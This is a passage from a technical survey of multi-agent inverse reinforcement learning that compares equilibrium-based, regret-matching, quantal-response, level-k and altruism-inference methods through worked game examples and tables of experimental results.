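That error may, however, come from how the decentralised method chooses among the many rewards consistent with Nash play, rather than from assuming the wrong equilibrium. The method had an error of 0.104 in the first game even when the agents were playing a Nash equilibrium, and its errors stay between 0.083 and 0.106 throughout the table, whether its assumption is right or wrong. Lin, Adams and Beling guided this choice for the methods with the correct equilibrium concept by building knowledge of the games into those methods' priors, such as that rewards depend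 mainly on getting home.

They also tested the recovered rewards in the cooperative case by having one agent plan with its recovered reward while the other kept its original policy. The error measure was the squared shortfall in the pair's total value, averaged over states.

| Reward used | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Correct concept | 0.099 | 0.00025 |
| Other agent ignored | 0.223 | 0.179 |
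| Decentralised, Nash assumed | 0.197 | 0.202 |

In the first game, the decentralised method's reward was less accurate than the single-agent method's but led to slightly better play. In the second, it was worse on both measures. Neither of the two wrong models was therefore better on both measures in both games.

### Results from simulated football

The direct comparison between equilibrium-based and single-agent IRL comes from a version of Littman's football game on a grid of the same size. The player with the ball can carry it to a goal square or, in this version, shoot from any position. A shot's chance of scoring depends only on the shooter's position. If both players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with a fixed *exchange probability*. The game has 800 states, each defined by the players' positions and which player has the ball.

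In *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) gave two learners the complete policies of players in a minimax equilibrium. One learner used the equilibrium-based quadratic program and the other used single-agent Bayesian IRL. Each computed a minimax policy for the reward it had recovered, and the two policies played each other for 5,000 rounds in each setting. The table shows the equilibrium-based learner's share of wins, excluding draws.

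| Prior mean | Exchange probability 0 | Exchange probability 0.6 | Exchange probability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 77% | 63% | 62% |
| Strong | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The weak mean reflects only the assumption that having the ball is good. The medium mean adds a rough idea of where the goals are, and the strong mean gives their exact squares. The demonstrations came from games with an exchange probability of 0.6, so the other two columns show how the rewards perform under new rules.

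The equilibrium-based learner won most of the decisive games in all nine settings. But its advantage varied oddly with the prior, so a single figure can't summarize how much better it plays. The single-agent learner won some games with the medium prior mean and none with the strong one, although the strong mean is closer to the truth.

### How much of the work the prior does

All nine settings used an informative covariance matrix, which specified that the reward for a shot depends only on the shooter's position and that all other actions in a given state earn the same reward. This greatly simplifies the learner's task, because a separate reward for every state and pair of actions would mean estimating more than 20,000 numbers.

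Lin and colleagues tested the effect of removing this information. They paired each of the three means with either the informative covariance matrix or a weak one in which the rewards are uncorrelated. The learner used the quadratic program and played against an opponent who knew the true reward. The table shows results for 10,000 rounds with an exchange probability of 0.4. The error is the typical gap between the recovered and true chances of scoring from each position.

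| Prior mean | Prior covariance | Error in scoring chances | Decisive games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0.454 | 0% |
| Medium | Weak | 0.217 | 38% |
| Strong | Weak | 0.206 | 38% |
| Weak | Strong | 0.067 | 50% |
| Medium | Strong | 0.039 | 50% |
| Strong | Strong | 0.026 | 49% |

Knowing which rewards were equal helped the learner far more than knowing roughly how large they were. With the weakest prior, it did worse than random play, which won 23%, even though it had the correct equilibrium model and knew both policies perfectly. With the strong covariance, it played as well as someone who knew the true reward, even if its initial guess at the rewards was poor.

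The prior matters most where the players' behaviour is uninformative. If the exchange probability is only 0.2, a player whose opponent gets in the way four times still keeps the ball about 41% of the time. Players therefore never shoot from positions where the chance of scoring is 0.3 or 0.1. Their policies show only that those shots are worse than running, so the recovered scoring chances there stay close to their prior values.

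Lin, Adams and Beling repeated the football experiment with a learner that didn't know the game was zero-sum and assumed only an adversarial equilibrium. The results below are for an exchange probability of 0.4. The percentages are of all games, including draws, so each side wins about 25% in an even match.

| Prior mean | Prior covariance | Won / lost against the true reward | Won / lost against single-agent Bayesian IRL |
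|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 0% / 32% | 0% / 0% |
| Medium | Weak | 5% / 30% | 6% / 0% |
| Strong | Weak | 15% / 31% | 14% / 0% |
| Weak | Strong | 20% / 25% | 25% / 0% |
| Medium | Strong | 25% / 25% | 29% / 10% |
| Strong | Strong | 25% / 25% | 26% / 0% |

With the weakest prior, neither learner scored against the other, even at exchange probabilities of 0 and 1, so modelling the game brought no advantage until the prior contained some useful information. With better priors, the equilibrium-based learner was clearly ahead, and the single-agent learner again scored only with the medium mean and strong covariance. With that prior and exchange probabilities of 0 and 1, the equilibrium-based learner won 71% and 68% of decisive games, much as in the 2014 comparison.

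The decentralised method never won a game in any of 18 settings. Its behaviour model was correct, since a minimax equilibrium in a zero-sum game is a Nash equilibrium. But as in the grid games, a correct equilibrium assumption helped little without a sensible way to choose among the rewards consistent with it.

### What the comparisons leave open

Both learners in the head-to-head football games were Bayesian with Gaussian priors, so the results compare two models of the demonstrators and don't show whether Bayesian or game-theoretic IRL is better. The single-agent learner also assumed that the demonstrators' choices were exactly optimal. A learner with that assumption would avoid the false preference in the opening example, so its losses don't measure how badly a Boltzmann-rational model would do.

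Nearly every test favored the equilibrium-based learners, because the researchers computed an equilibrium from the true reward and then gave the resulting policies to a method that assumed the same equilibrium. Lin, Adams and Beling acknowledge this match as one reason for their accurate results in the grid games, along with noise-free movement and strong prior information. The tests show how ignoring the game can hurt a learner's results when the players are in a known equilibrium. They provide little evidence about players who are still learning, make mistakes or have settled into an equilibrium the learner doesn't expect.

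The learner also had complete policies, which would rarely be available. In the first grid game, which has 72 states, Lin, Adams and Beling took the utilitarian Nash equilibrium and replaced the policies in some randomly chosen states with uniformly random behaviour.

| States with missing policies | Error in the recovered reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.116 |
| 15 | 0.117 |

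A gap in one state raised the error from zero to 0.052, and with ten gaps the method did slightly worse than the decentralised method did with complete policies. The constraints treat the random behaviour used to fill the gaps as a deliberate equilibrium choice, so the program distorts the reward to fit it. A method with a noisy likelihood could give doubtful states less weight.

Xiaomin Lin and Peter Beling also wrote both papers that compare the methods. They extended the single-agent baseline to rewards that depend on actions, and Lin, Adams and Beling extended the decentralised baseline in the same way. Both adaptations may be fair, but independent researchers might have tuned the baselines differently.

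### Matching regret instead of estimating policies

A learner that sees only a few rounds cannot reconstruct complete policies, particularly with many players. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) address this problem for games in which each player moves once. They aim to predict behaviour, and they assume that each player's reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights w.

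Their method relies on deviations, which are rules such as "whenever you would take the highway, take the back road instead". A deviation's regret is how much a player would gain on average by following it. The learner looks for a prediction σ̂ whose largest regret is no greater than that of the observed behaviour σ, whatever the weights:

Regret(σ̂ | w) ≤ Regret(σ | w) for every w

If the observed behaviour is close to a correlated equilibrium under the true weights, the predicted behaviour is too. This guarantee holds even though the learner does not know the weights, much as Syed and Schapire's minimax learner guarantees a minimum performance without knowing the reward.

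Checking every possible w directly would be impossible, but Waugh and colleagues prove that checking a set of linear constraints is equivalent. The constraints compare the average effects of deviations. For example, switching from the highway to the back road might save drivers two minutes on average and burn an extra half litre of fuel. Each deviation's average effect on time and fuel in the predicted behaviour must equal some weighted average of the effects of deviations in the observed behaviour. Waugh and colleagues call the set of behaviours that satisfy these constraints the *inverse correlated equilibrium* polytope.

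Many predictions usually qualify, so the learner chooses the one with the highest entropy. The result resembles maximum entropy IRL, with regret in place of reward:

P(outcome) ∝ exp(−Σ_f regret_f(outcome | θ_f))

Here θ_f is the list of feature weights the method learns for deviation f. Outcomes that players would regret are less likely. The learner can average the lists for all the deviations to get a single reward.

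The method needs few observations because it estimates only the effects of deviations rather than the probability of each outcome. Waugh and colleagues tested it on seven simulated drivers who each chose one of four routes home. There were 16,384 possible outcomes but only 84 ways for a driver to swap one route for another. After just 16 observations, the method's predictions were almost as good as they ever became, and better than those of maximum entropy IRL applied to each driver separately. Counting how often each outcome occurred became more accurate only after about 10,000 observations.

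They also changed the game and predicted the new traffic without further demonstrations. They compared their method with logistic regression, which uses the same features but doesn't model how drivers respond to each other. Lower scores are better. The true behaviour scores about 2.7 and a uniform guess about 6.8.

| Change | Logistic regression | Inverse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
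| Extra driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Fuel shortage | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Roadworks | 3.35 | 2.97 |

The method did well even though its assumptions didn't fully match the demonstrators. The simulated drivers had coordinated to maximise their total reward, a goal that the method's constraints don't represent.

A longer version of *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) uses real data from a laboratory experiment in which groups of four students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. When the only feature was expected payoff, inverse correlated equilibrium predicted their choices better than a single-agent maximum entropy model at every sample size. But the students' recent experience explained much of what had looked like strategic behaviour. When both methods also had summaries of earlier rounds, the gap narrowed,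 and the single-agent model was better when data were scarce.

The other data set covered six mid-priced hotel chains in 40 Texas counties over 15 years. The task was to predict which chains would open or close a hotel in each quarter. Compared with a model that used no information about the counties, inverse correlated equilibrium reduced the prediction error by 6.3%, single-agent maximum entropy IRL by 4.3% and logistic regression by 2.6%. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, but inverse correlated equilibrium was better at predicting which one.

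These tests avoid the main weakness of the football results, which is that the behaviour was generated from an equilibrium. But the improvement is much smaller. The hotel chains' true rewards are unknown, as the Pittsburgh taxi drivers' were, so the hotel test can only check predictions.

### One learning problem per player

Equilibrium-based methods can be slow because finding an equilibrium is often much harder than finding one agent's best policy. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) avoids that step by assuming that the demonstrators are in a Nash equilibrium. Each player's policy is then optimal when the other players' policies are fixed, so the learner can run an ordinary single-agent IRL method for one player at a time. The rewards can be neural networks, which lets the method work with continuous states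 and actions.

Fu and colleagues prove that the observed play is then an approximate equilibrium of the recovered rewards. In games where everyone moves once, they also prove that policies trained on those rewards form an approximate equilibrium under the true rewards. This second proof doesn't extend to general Markov games, where one player's actions can change the situations the others face.

Fu and colleagues tested a game in which one simulated agent tries to reach a landmark while another pushes it away. With their method, the larger of the two players' regrets was 0.067, compared with 0.011 for the demonstrators and 41.3 for random policies. The figure was 0.033 for a multi-agent method that trains all the players together and 0.032 for direct imitation. Fu and colleagues consider the three methods roughly equivalent. However, the agent heading for the landmark earned −6.50 on average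 with their method, against −3.84 for the demonstrator, so the players didn't reproduce the original outcome even though their regret was small.

This approach explains the observed play but can miss the structure of the game. Fu and colleagues gave it demonstrations of Chicken in which one driver always swerved and the other always went straight. For the first driver, it recovered a reward of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, regardless of what the other driver does. For the second, the values were 0.267 for going straight and −0.233 for swerving. Under these rewards the drivers have no conflict, since one prefers swerving and the other prefers going straight.

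The demonstrated behaviour is an equilibrium under both the true and recovered rewards, so the error has no effect while the drivers stay the same. But suppose the second driver later meets someone who always goes straight. Under the recovered reward, it goes straight too and takes a penalty of 10, when swerving would have meant a penalty of 1. As in the opening example, the learner has recovered how good each action was against the old opponent but not how that would change against a new one.

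Fu and colleagues tested this kind of change in a simulated first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The learner inferred one bidder's reward from auctions with three rivals, then bid against rivals who valued the item less. One version of the learner represented the reward as a neural network, while the other assumed the auction's rules and learned only how much the bidder valued the item.

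| Bidder | Average payoff, original rivals | Average payoff, new rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copy of the old bidding policy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Recovered reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Recovered reward, valuation only | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network reward did no better against the new rivals than copying the old bids. The version that learned only a valuation earned almost as much as the true reward. The rules already specified what the bidder gains or loses for every combination of bids, so this version had to infer only one number, the valuation, from the bidder's behaviour.

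## What if the players are only roughly rational?

Methods that assume an exact equilibrium do not allow for mistakes. If players never take an action in equilibrium, that action has probability zero under the true reward, and a Bayesian learner that observes it even once must rule that reward out.

Suppose the ranger and poacher's reserve has a third site, in the east, which the ranger can't guard and where the poacher always gains 1. In the Nash equilibrium, the northern and southern sites each earn the poacher 4/3 on average, so the poacher never goes east. Now suppose the poacher goes there by mistake on one day in fifty. A learner knows everything about the game except what the eastern site is worth.

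A poacher in Nash equilibrium would never visit the site if it were worth less than 4/3, and would go nowhere else if it were worth more. Only a value of 4/3 allows occasional visits, so the learner infers that value. It would infer the same value if the poacher went east on one day in a thousand.

In a quantal response equilibrium, the share of trips east changes gradually with the site's value.

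| Value of the eastern site | Trips east, Nash equilibrium | Trips east, quantal response with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.9% |
| 4/3 | Any share | 35% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 74% |

A rate of one trip in fifty now implies a value of about 1, which is correct. The mistakes now help estimate the site's value, because rarer trips indicate a less valuable site.

The answer still depends on β. If the learner assumed β = 1, it would expect a careless poacher to go east often, and it could explain the rare trips there only by giving the site a value of about −1.9. In this example, the learner could detect the error from the other trips because it knows what the north and south are worth. A poacher with β = 1 would divide those trips almost evenly, while one with β = 10 would go south nearly twice as often as north.

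Bergerson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed how multi-agent methods handle imperfect players and concluded that Nash equilibrium is a poor model of human behaviour. Bergerson also described a method that applies quantal response to drivers competing for passengers. In two trials, the method scored 0.22 and 0.33 on a measure of mismatch with the drivers' behaviour, compared with 0.94 and 1.08 for the better of its two baselines.

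Quantal response doesn't always give a single prediction. Bergerson notes that the equilibrium is unique when the noise is large enough. Suppose two drivers each gain 4 if they keep to the same side of the road and nothing otherwise. With β = 0.25, the only quantal response equilibrium has both choosing a side at random. With β = 1, where choices are less noisy, there are two more equilibria, one in which each driver keeps left 98% of the time and one in which each keeps right just as often. Computing a likelihood then requires knowing which equilibrium the drivers reached.

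### Multi-agent adversarial IRL

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Lantao Yu, Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon (2019), extends adversarial IRL to Markov games. Its method, MA-AIRL, uses neural networks and doesn't require the transition probabilities. It assumes a new kind of noisy equilibrium, the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*.

This equilibrium comes from an imagined process in which the players take turns revising their plans before anyone acts. At each turn, one player looks at the others' current plans and chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). Over many turns, the frequency of each combination of actions settles down, and these long-run frequencies are the equilibrium. In a game with several steps, the calculation starts from the last step and works backwards, using action values in place of rewards.

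For the two drivers with β = 1, this gives one answer instead of three. They keep to the same side 98% of the time and choose left and right equally often. Their choices are correlated because each responds to the other's actual plan, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium each responds only to the other's average behaviour.

The definition is less natural when the players' interests conflict. With two sites and β = 1, the ranger and poacher end up at the same site 7% of the time if the poacher revises last in each round, and 93% if the ranger does. In the quantal response equilibrium, where neither sees the other's plan, they do so 49% of the time. Yu, Song and Ermon acknowledge that the players' choice rules may not be consistent with a single distribution, but they expect the procedure to work well when a large data set determines those rules. The policies that MA-AIRL trains also don't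 depend on the order of moves, because each player chooses using only the current state.

Fitting the rewards directly would require the probability of each joint action, which has no simple formula. MA-AIRL instead uses a *pseudolikelihood*, which multiplies together each player's probability of acting as it did given what the others did:

Πᵢ P(aᵢ | s, the other players' actions)

The joint probability that both drivers keep left is 0.49. The pseudolikelihood of the same outcome is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.96, and the learner can calculate it without knowing how often the pair settles on the left. Yu, Song and Ermon prove that, with enough demonstrations, maximising the pseudolikelihood gives the same rewards as maximising the joint likelihood. The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from a unique equilibrium of the new kind.

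Even the pseudolikelihood involves a sum over every possible trajectory, so MA-AIRL approximates it by training two networks for each player. One is a policy qᵢ that tries to behave like the demonstrator. The other is a *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(fᵢ) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s))

The function fᵢ has two parts:

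fᵢ = gᵢ(s, a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s)

Here gᵢ is the recovered reward and hᵢ is a potential that absorbs shaping. The policy's reward is log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ), which simplifies to fᵢ − log qᵢ. The −log qᵢ term is an entropy bonus, as in maximum causal entropy.

If training succeeds, the discriminator can't distinguish the policy from the demonstrator, and its output Dᵢ is 0.5 everywhere. In MA-GAIL, a multi-agent imitation method from 2018, the discriminator's output is the only reward signal, so by this point the signal no longer distinguishes better actions from worse ones. In MA-AIRL, Dᵢ = 0.5 implies fᵢ = log qᵢ, so fᵢ is still higher for more likely actions.

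Yu, Song and Ermon compared the two methods on three simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrated episodes of 50 steps each. In the cooperative navigation task, three agents had to reach three landmarks. In the cooperative communication task, a speaker guided a listener to a landmark. In the competitive task, keep-away, one agent headed for a target while an adversary tried to work out which target it was and block the way. The table gives the correlations between recovered and true rewards from *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, all averaged over the agents.

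| Task | Pearson, MA-GAIL | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MA-GAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Communication | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-away | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

MA-AIRL was more accurate than MA-GAIL throughout, but MA-GAIL was a weak baseline because it is designed to copy behaviour. In the navigation task, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and fell sharply during training, as the theory predicts. MA-AIRL's result in the competitive task was moderate. Its Pearson correlation of 0.694 means that a linear relationship accounts for only about half of the variation in the true reward.

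The average returns in the cooperative tasks were much closer. Higher is better.

| Task | Demonstrators | MA-GAIL | MA-AIRL | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −43.2 | −52.8 | −47.5 | −391.3 |
| Communication | −12.71 | −12.81 | −12.73 | −125.8 |

In keep-away, the agent heading for the target earned −6.80 when demonstrators played both roles. Against an adversary played by a demonstrator, MA-AIRL's agent earned −6.79 and MA-GAIL's earned −6.98, differences smaller than the reported spread of about 0.3. MA-AIRL's adversary did stand out, holding the demonstrator to −7.37, compared with −6.92 for MA-GAIL's adversary.

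The demonstrators had learned to play from the true reward, and the researchers added no further mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how MA-AIRL copes with poor play, although handling such play was part of the reason for using a noisy equilibrium. The researchers also didn't train new policies from scratch on the recovered rewards, so it isn't clear how well an agent would learn from those rewards alone.

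### Comparing demonstrators with equilibrium play

A learner can also allow for mistakes without modelling how they arise. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, point out that hardly anyone believes Go players find a Nash equilibrium. They assume only that the demonstrators play a zero-sum game reasonably well, and look for a reward under which the demonstrators lose little against equilibrium opponents.

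For a candidate reward R, let f\* and g\* be the two players' equilibrium policies, and f_E and g_E the demonstrators' policies. If V_R is player 1's value under that reward, the learner minimises

V_R(f\*, g_E) − V_R(f_E, g\*)

The first term is what player 1 would earn by playing the equilibrium strategy against the second demonstrator, and the second term is what the first demonstrator would earn against a player 2 who plays the equilibrium strategy. The difference is the total that the two demonstrators lose by not playing the equilibrium. It is never negative, and the method doesn't require it to be zero.

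The learner alternates between two steps:

1. Find the equilibrium for the current reward by training each player against an opponent that learns to exploit it.
2. Once those policies are close enough to an equilibrium, adjust the reward to reduce the demonstrators' loss.

To estimate the loss, the learner starts from a recorded state and lets one demonstrator make the first move. Both players then follow the equilibrium policies, so the learner doesn't need to estimate what the demonstrators would do in states the recording doesn't cover. An extra term in the objective rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Neural networks represent the reward and policies, so the method can handle larger games than the quadratic programs, but it requires the transition probabilities.

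In the three-site game, the poacher goes east on one day in fifty and loses 1/3 each time, so the average loss under the true reward is about 0.007. An exact-equilibrium method would rule out the true reward, but this learner doesn't. If the eastern site were worth 4/3, though, the trips east would not be mistakes and the loss would be zero. So, apart from the effect of the extra term, the learner still ranks that wrong reward above the true one.

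The measure also misses some serious mistakes. An equilibrium ranger makes the north and south equally profitable, so a poacher who goes north every day loses nothing against her. But a ranger who noticed the pattern could catch the poacher every time.

Wang and Klabjan report that their method recovers good rewards and policies regardless of the quality of the demonstrations. According to Bergerson, they tested it on a predator-prey game between two teams of two on a five-by-five grid, where it was less sensitive to the demonstrators' skill than Bayesian and decentralised multi-agent IRL. The three-site example shows that such a result can't hold for every game and every kind of mistake.

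### Recommending a policy from many possible games

*Bayesian Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Policy Recommendation* (Martin and Sandholm, 2021) combines quantal response with a full posterior. In the paper's problem, an outsider observes two players' actions and the resulting states in a zero-sum game, but not the rewards, and must then recommend a policy for player 1.

For each candidate game, the learner works backwards from the last step, solving a small game in every state to compute how the players would behave. It can assume either Nash or quantal response play. In a zero-sum game with one move each, the quantal response equilibrium is unique because it is the solution of a game in which both players also receive an entropy bonus. The likelihood of each recorded step is the product of three probabilities, one for each player's action and one for the next state. If the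 learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it can infer them along with the rewards.

The learner draws a batch of games from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo and chooses the policy π₁ that maximises

average over sampled games g of min_π₂ u(g, π₁, π₂)

Here u is player 1's expected return. The opponent knows which game it is playing and responds as well as possible, while the learner must choose one policy for all the possible games. The chosen policy minimises average exploitability under the posterior. The learner averages over rewards, as a Bayesian would, but plans for the worst-case opponent, whereas in minimax apprenticeship learning it plans for the worst-case reward.

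The policy with the highest expected reward can differ from the best policy for the most probable game, even without an opponent. Martin and Sandholm give the example of two actions whose rewards are (1, 0) with probability 60% and (0, 2) with probability 40%. The first action is best in the more probable case, but it earns 0.6 on average, while the second earns 0.8.

A policy can also be safe when the posterior doesn't settle an important question. In the two-by-two game where a learner couldn't tell from observed play whether the row player gained by matching or by differing, the equilibrium is the same either way, and the row player uses its first action a third of the time. Martin and Sandholm's method would recommend that strategy, which has zero exploitability in both cases. A learner that assumed one case and tried to exploit a predictable opponent could lose heavily.

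Martin and Sandholm's main experiment used randomly generated games with three states, three actions per player and ten time steps. The learner observed ten episodes between players in a quantal response equilibrium with β = 10, and had to infer 27 rewards, each between 0 and 1. They compared three recommendations: the Bayesian policy, the equilibrium of the single most probable game, and a policy that imitated player 1. They then negated all the rewards and asked for a recommendation in the new game, without further observations.

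In both of the plotted random games, the Bayesian policy had the lowest regret before and after the change, provided the sampler had run long enough. The Bayesian policy also did best in a larger game in which player 1 moves through a maze while player 2 tries to bomb player 1's next position. Player 1 preferred open areas because it had fewer places to go in a corridor and so was easier to hit.

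This design put imitation at a large disadvantage. Imitation estimated a separate policy for every state and time step, so ten episodes gave it about three observations per estimate. It then added three imaginary observations, one per action, to smooth each estimate. After the rewards changed sign, it was copying a player with the opposite aim. The comparison with the most probable game is a better test of keeping a full posterior, but the learner had the correct β and a prior that matched how the researchers generated the rewards. Martin and Sandholm suggest that a learner could also infer each player's β. They measure only policy quality, so their results don't show how accurate the sampled rewards were.

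### Players who think only a few steps ahead

In a quantal response equilibrium, players make noisy choices but correctly anticipate each other's noise. In *level-k* models, each player reasons for a limited number of steps. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, and each higher-level player responds to an opponent one level below. In quantal level-k models, these responses are Boltzmann-rational.

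Suppose a level-0 ranger or poacher picks one of the original two sites at random, and β = 1.

| Poacher | Trips north |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 73% |
| Level 2 | 40% |
| Level 3 | 18% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 47% |

All four poachers have the same reward. A learner that assumed quantal response with β = 1 couldn't explain the level-1 poacher's behavior, because no value for the northern site would make a quantal-response poacher with that β go there more than half the time. If the site were more valuable, the ranger would guard it more.

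*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) cites evidence from behavioural economics that level-k models predict people's choices in simultaneous-move games better than quantal response does. It combines level-k reasoning with cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people systematically depart from maximising expected reward.

The Allais paradox, which Bergerson describes, is a departure of this kind. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of values to the prizes makes both preferences consistent with expected value. Adding Boltzmann noise doesn't explain this pattern either, because it makes mistakes more common but still predicts that people will choose the better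 option more often.

Prospect theory allows people to give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. Tian and colleagues use the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is now a measure of distortion and not the discount factor. With γ = 0.5, their setting, a 10% chance of the better of two outcomes counts as about 20%, and a 90% chance counts as about 59%. Larger gains also bring diminishing satisfaction, with a gain of x counting as x^0.7.

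The model was tested on two simulated agents leaving a room by different doors. A level-0 agent gives way to the other's planned move. A level-1 agent expects the other to yield in this way, so it moves aggressively, while a level-2 agent expects aggression and holds back. Two level-1 agents often collided, and a mixed pair did best. Distorted probabilities made level-1 agents less sure that the other would yield, which reduced collisions. They also made level-2 agents overestimate the chance that an aggressive opponent would yield, so pairs with a level-2 agent did worse.

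For the inverse problem, the learner received 100 pairs of trajectories from agents at mixed levels. Within each trajectory, it used Bayes' rule to update its belief about each agent's level. It then used gradient ascent to adjust the reward weights and the distortion γ to make the observed actions more probable. It identified one agent's level correctly in 86% of cases and the other's in 92%, compared with about half for guessing between levels 1 and 2.

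The recovered rewards had an average Pearson correlation of 0.879 with the true ones, compared with 0.538 for a maximum entropy baseline. The Spearman correlations were 0.824 and 0.763 for the two agents, compared with 0.529 and 0.471 for the baseline. The baseline treated each agent as a follower who already knew the other's path and ignored both limited reasoning and risk, so the comparison doesn't show which of these choices lowered its correlations. The demonstrators also followed the learner's model exactly, including a fixed β of 1.

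Real drivers may not stay at one reasoning level. Bergerson describes a related method that also infers rewards and reasoning levels together and was tested on recordings of cars merging into traffic. The method assumes that the levels remain constant, but the inferred levels fluctuated while the drivers competed for priority.

### Players who care about each other

Someone who helps another player may enjoy the task itself or may want the other player to do well. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two by giving each agent i an intrinsic reward rᵢ and an altruism level λᵢ. In a group of n agents, its full reward is

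Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × (sum of the other agents' intrinsic rewards)

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative λ wants others to do badly. In a pair, an agent with λ = 1 values its partner's welfare as much as its own.

Suppose one cook loses 1 by holding a door for another, who gains 4. If the first cook weights the other's gain by λ = 0.5, holding the door is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. A selfish cook who enjoys holding doors could also get a reward of 1, so a learner who watches only this pair can't tell which kind of cook it is seeing. If a new partner gains only 1 from the open door, the altruist's reward falls to −0.5, while the selfish cook's stays at 1.

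Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching agents in different groups can resolve the ambiguity in general. In an n-player game, n + 1 agents are enough if the learner sees each in two groups that lead to sufficiently different behaviour. It can then recover the altruism levels exactly, and the intrinsic rewards up to an added constant. The proof assumes that the learner sees the exact quantal response policies. It also treats these equilibria as unique for each reward, which isn't always true, as the example of the two drivers shows. The model also assumes the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone.

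Two Bayesian methods infer rewards from players who are only roughly rational. The direct method uses quantal response as the likelihood and averages over possible values of the rationality parameter β. It is slow because it has to solve for the equilibrium under every candidate reward. The two-step method first infers a posterior over the agents' policies from the recorded actions, then gives each reward a weight that falls exponentially with how far those policies are from being optimal under it.

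There are two ways to measure this distance. The best-response gap is the most any agent could gain by changing its policy, with the entropy bonus included. The soft-response gap is how much an agent's policy differs from a Boltzmann-rational response to the others, and it can be computed from the action values of the current policies alone. Both compare an agent's policy with how it could have responded to the other agents' actual policies, whereas Wang and Klabjan compare it with play against an equilibrium opponent. Both gaps can therefore detect the ranger's mistake if she never reacts to a poacher who always goes north.

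The two-step method still treats quantal response equilibrium as the standard of good play, because both gaps are zero exactly when the agents are in that equilibrium. Villin and Dimitrakakis present the method as free of the quantal response assumption, but it relaxes only how closely agents must follow the equilibrium. They also say it is unclear whether either gap captures human irrationality.

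The main experiment used random three-player games with 512 states. The players came from a pool of four agents, so there were four possible groups. Each method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four. The table shows the error in the inferred altruism levels, scaled so that a random guess has an expected error of 1.

| Method | Four groups | One group |
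|---|---|---|
| Two-step, soft-response gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Two-step, best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct, quantal response | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Marginal Q-learning | Not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | Not tested | 3.313 |

MA-AIRL and marginal Q-learning, a newer multi-agent method, didn't originally model altruism. Villin and Dimitrakakis added it to both methods' reward models and supplied the true β, but didn't extend either method to several groups. Even with one group, the direct method was far more accurate than both. MA-AIRL's altruism estimates were worse than guessing, so its high reward correlations from 2019 don't mean it can explain why an agent has a given reward.

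With several groups, the two-step method with the soft-response gap was the most accurate, and its error in the intrinsic rewards was about 24 times smaller than MA-AIRL's. In four-player games, the direct method became less accurate with more trajectories, which Villin and Dimitrakakis attribute to the difficulty of fitting equilibria to larger data sets. All the demonstrators played a quantal response equilibrium, so these tests don't show that the two-step method works better for other kinds of imperfect play.

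A second experiment tested what a learner could do with the separated rewards. Three simulated chefs, all selfish or slightly hostile to each other, worked in pairs in a kitchen based on the game Overcooked. After learning from 1,000 trajectories, an assistant replaced one chef in a pair. The researchers set the assistant's altruism level, from strongly hostile to strongly helpful. The last column shows the gap between the remaining chef's results with this assistant and with one that knew the true rewards.

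| Method | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in partner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, three groups | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Two-step, one group | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Marginal Q-learning, one group | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the demonstrators | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.548 |

The two-step method used the soft-response gap here. With three groups, it produced a helpful assistant even though none of the demonstrators was helpful. With one group, it estimated altruism only slightly better than marginal Q-learning did, so most of its advantage came from seeing the chefs with different partners. Making the marginal Q-learning assistant more altruistic did not help its partner, and sometimes the partner did worse.

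## What if the demonstrator is trying to teach?

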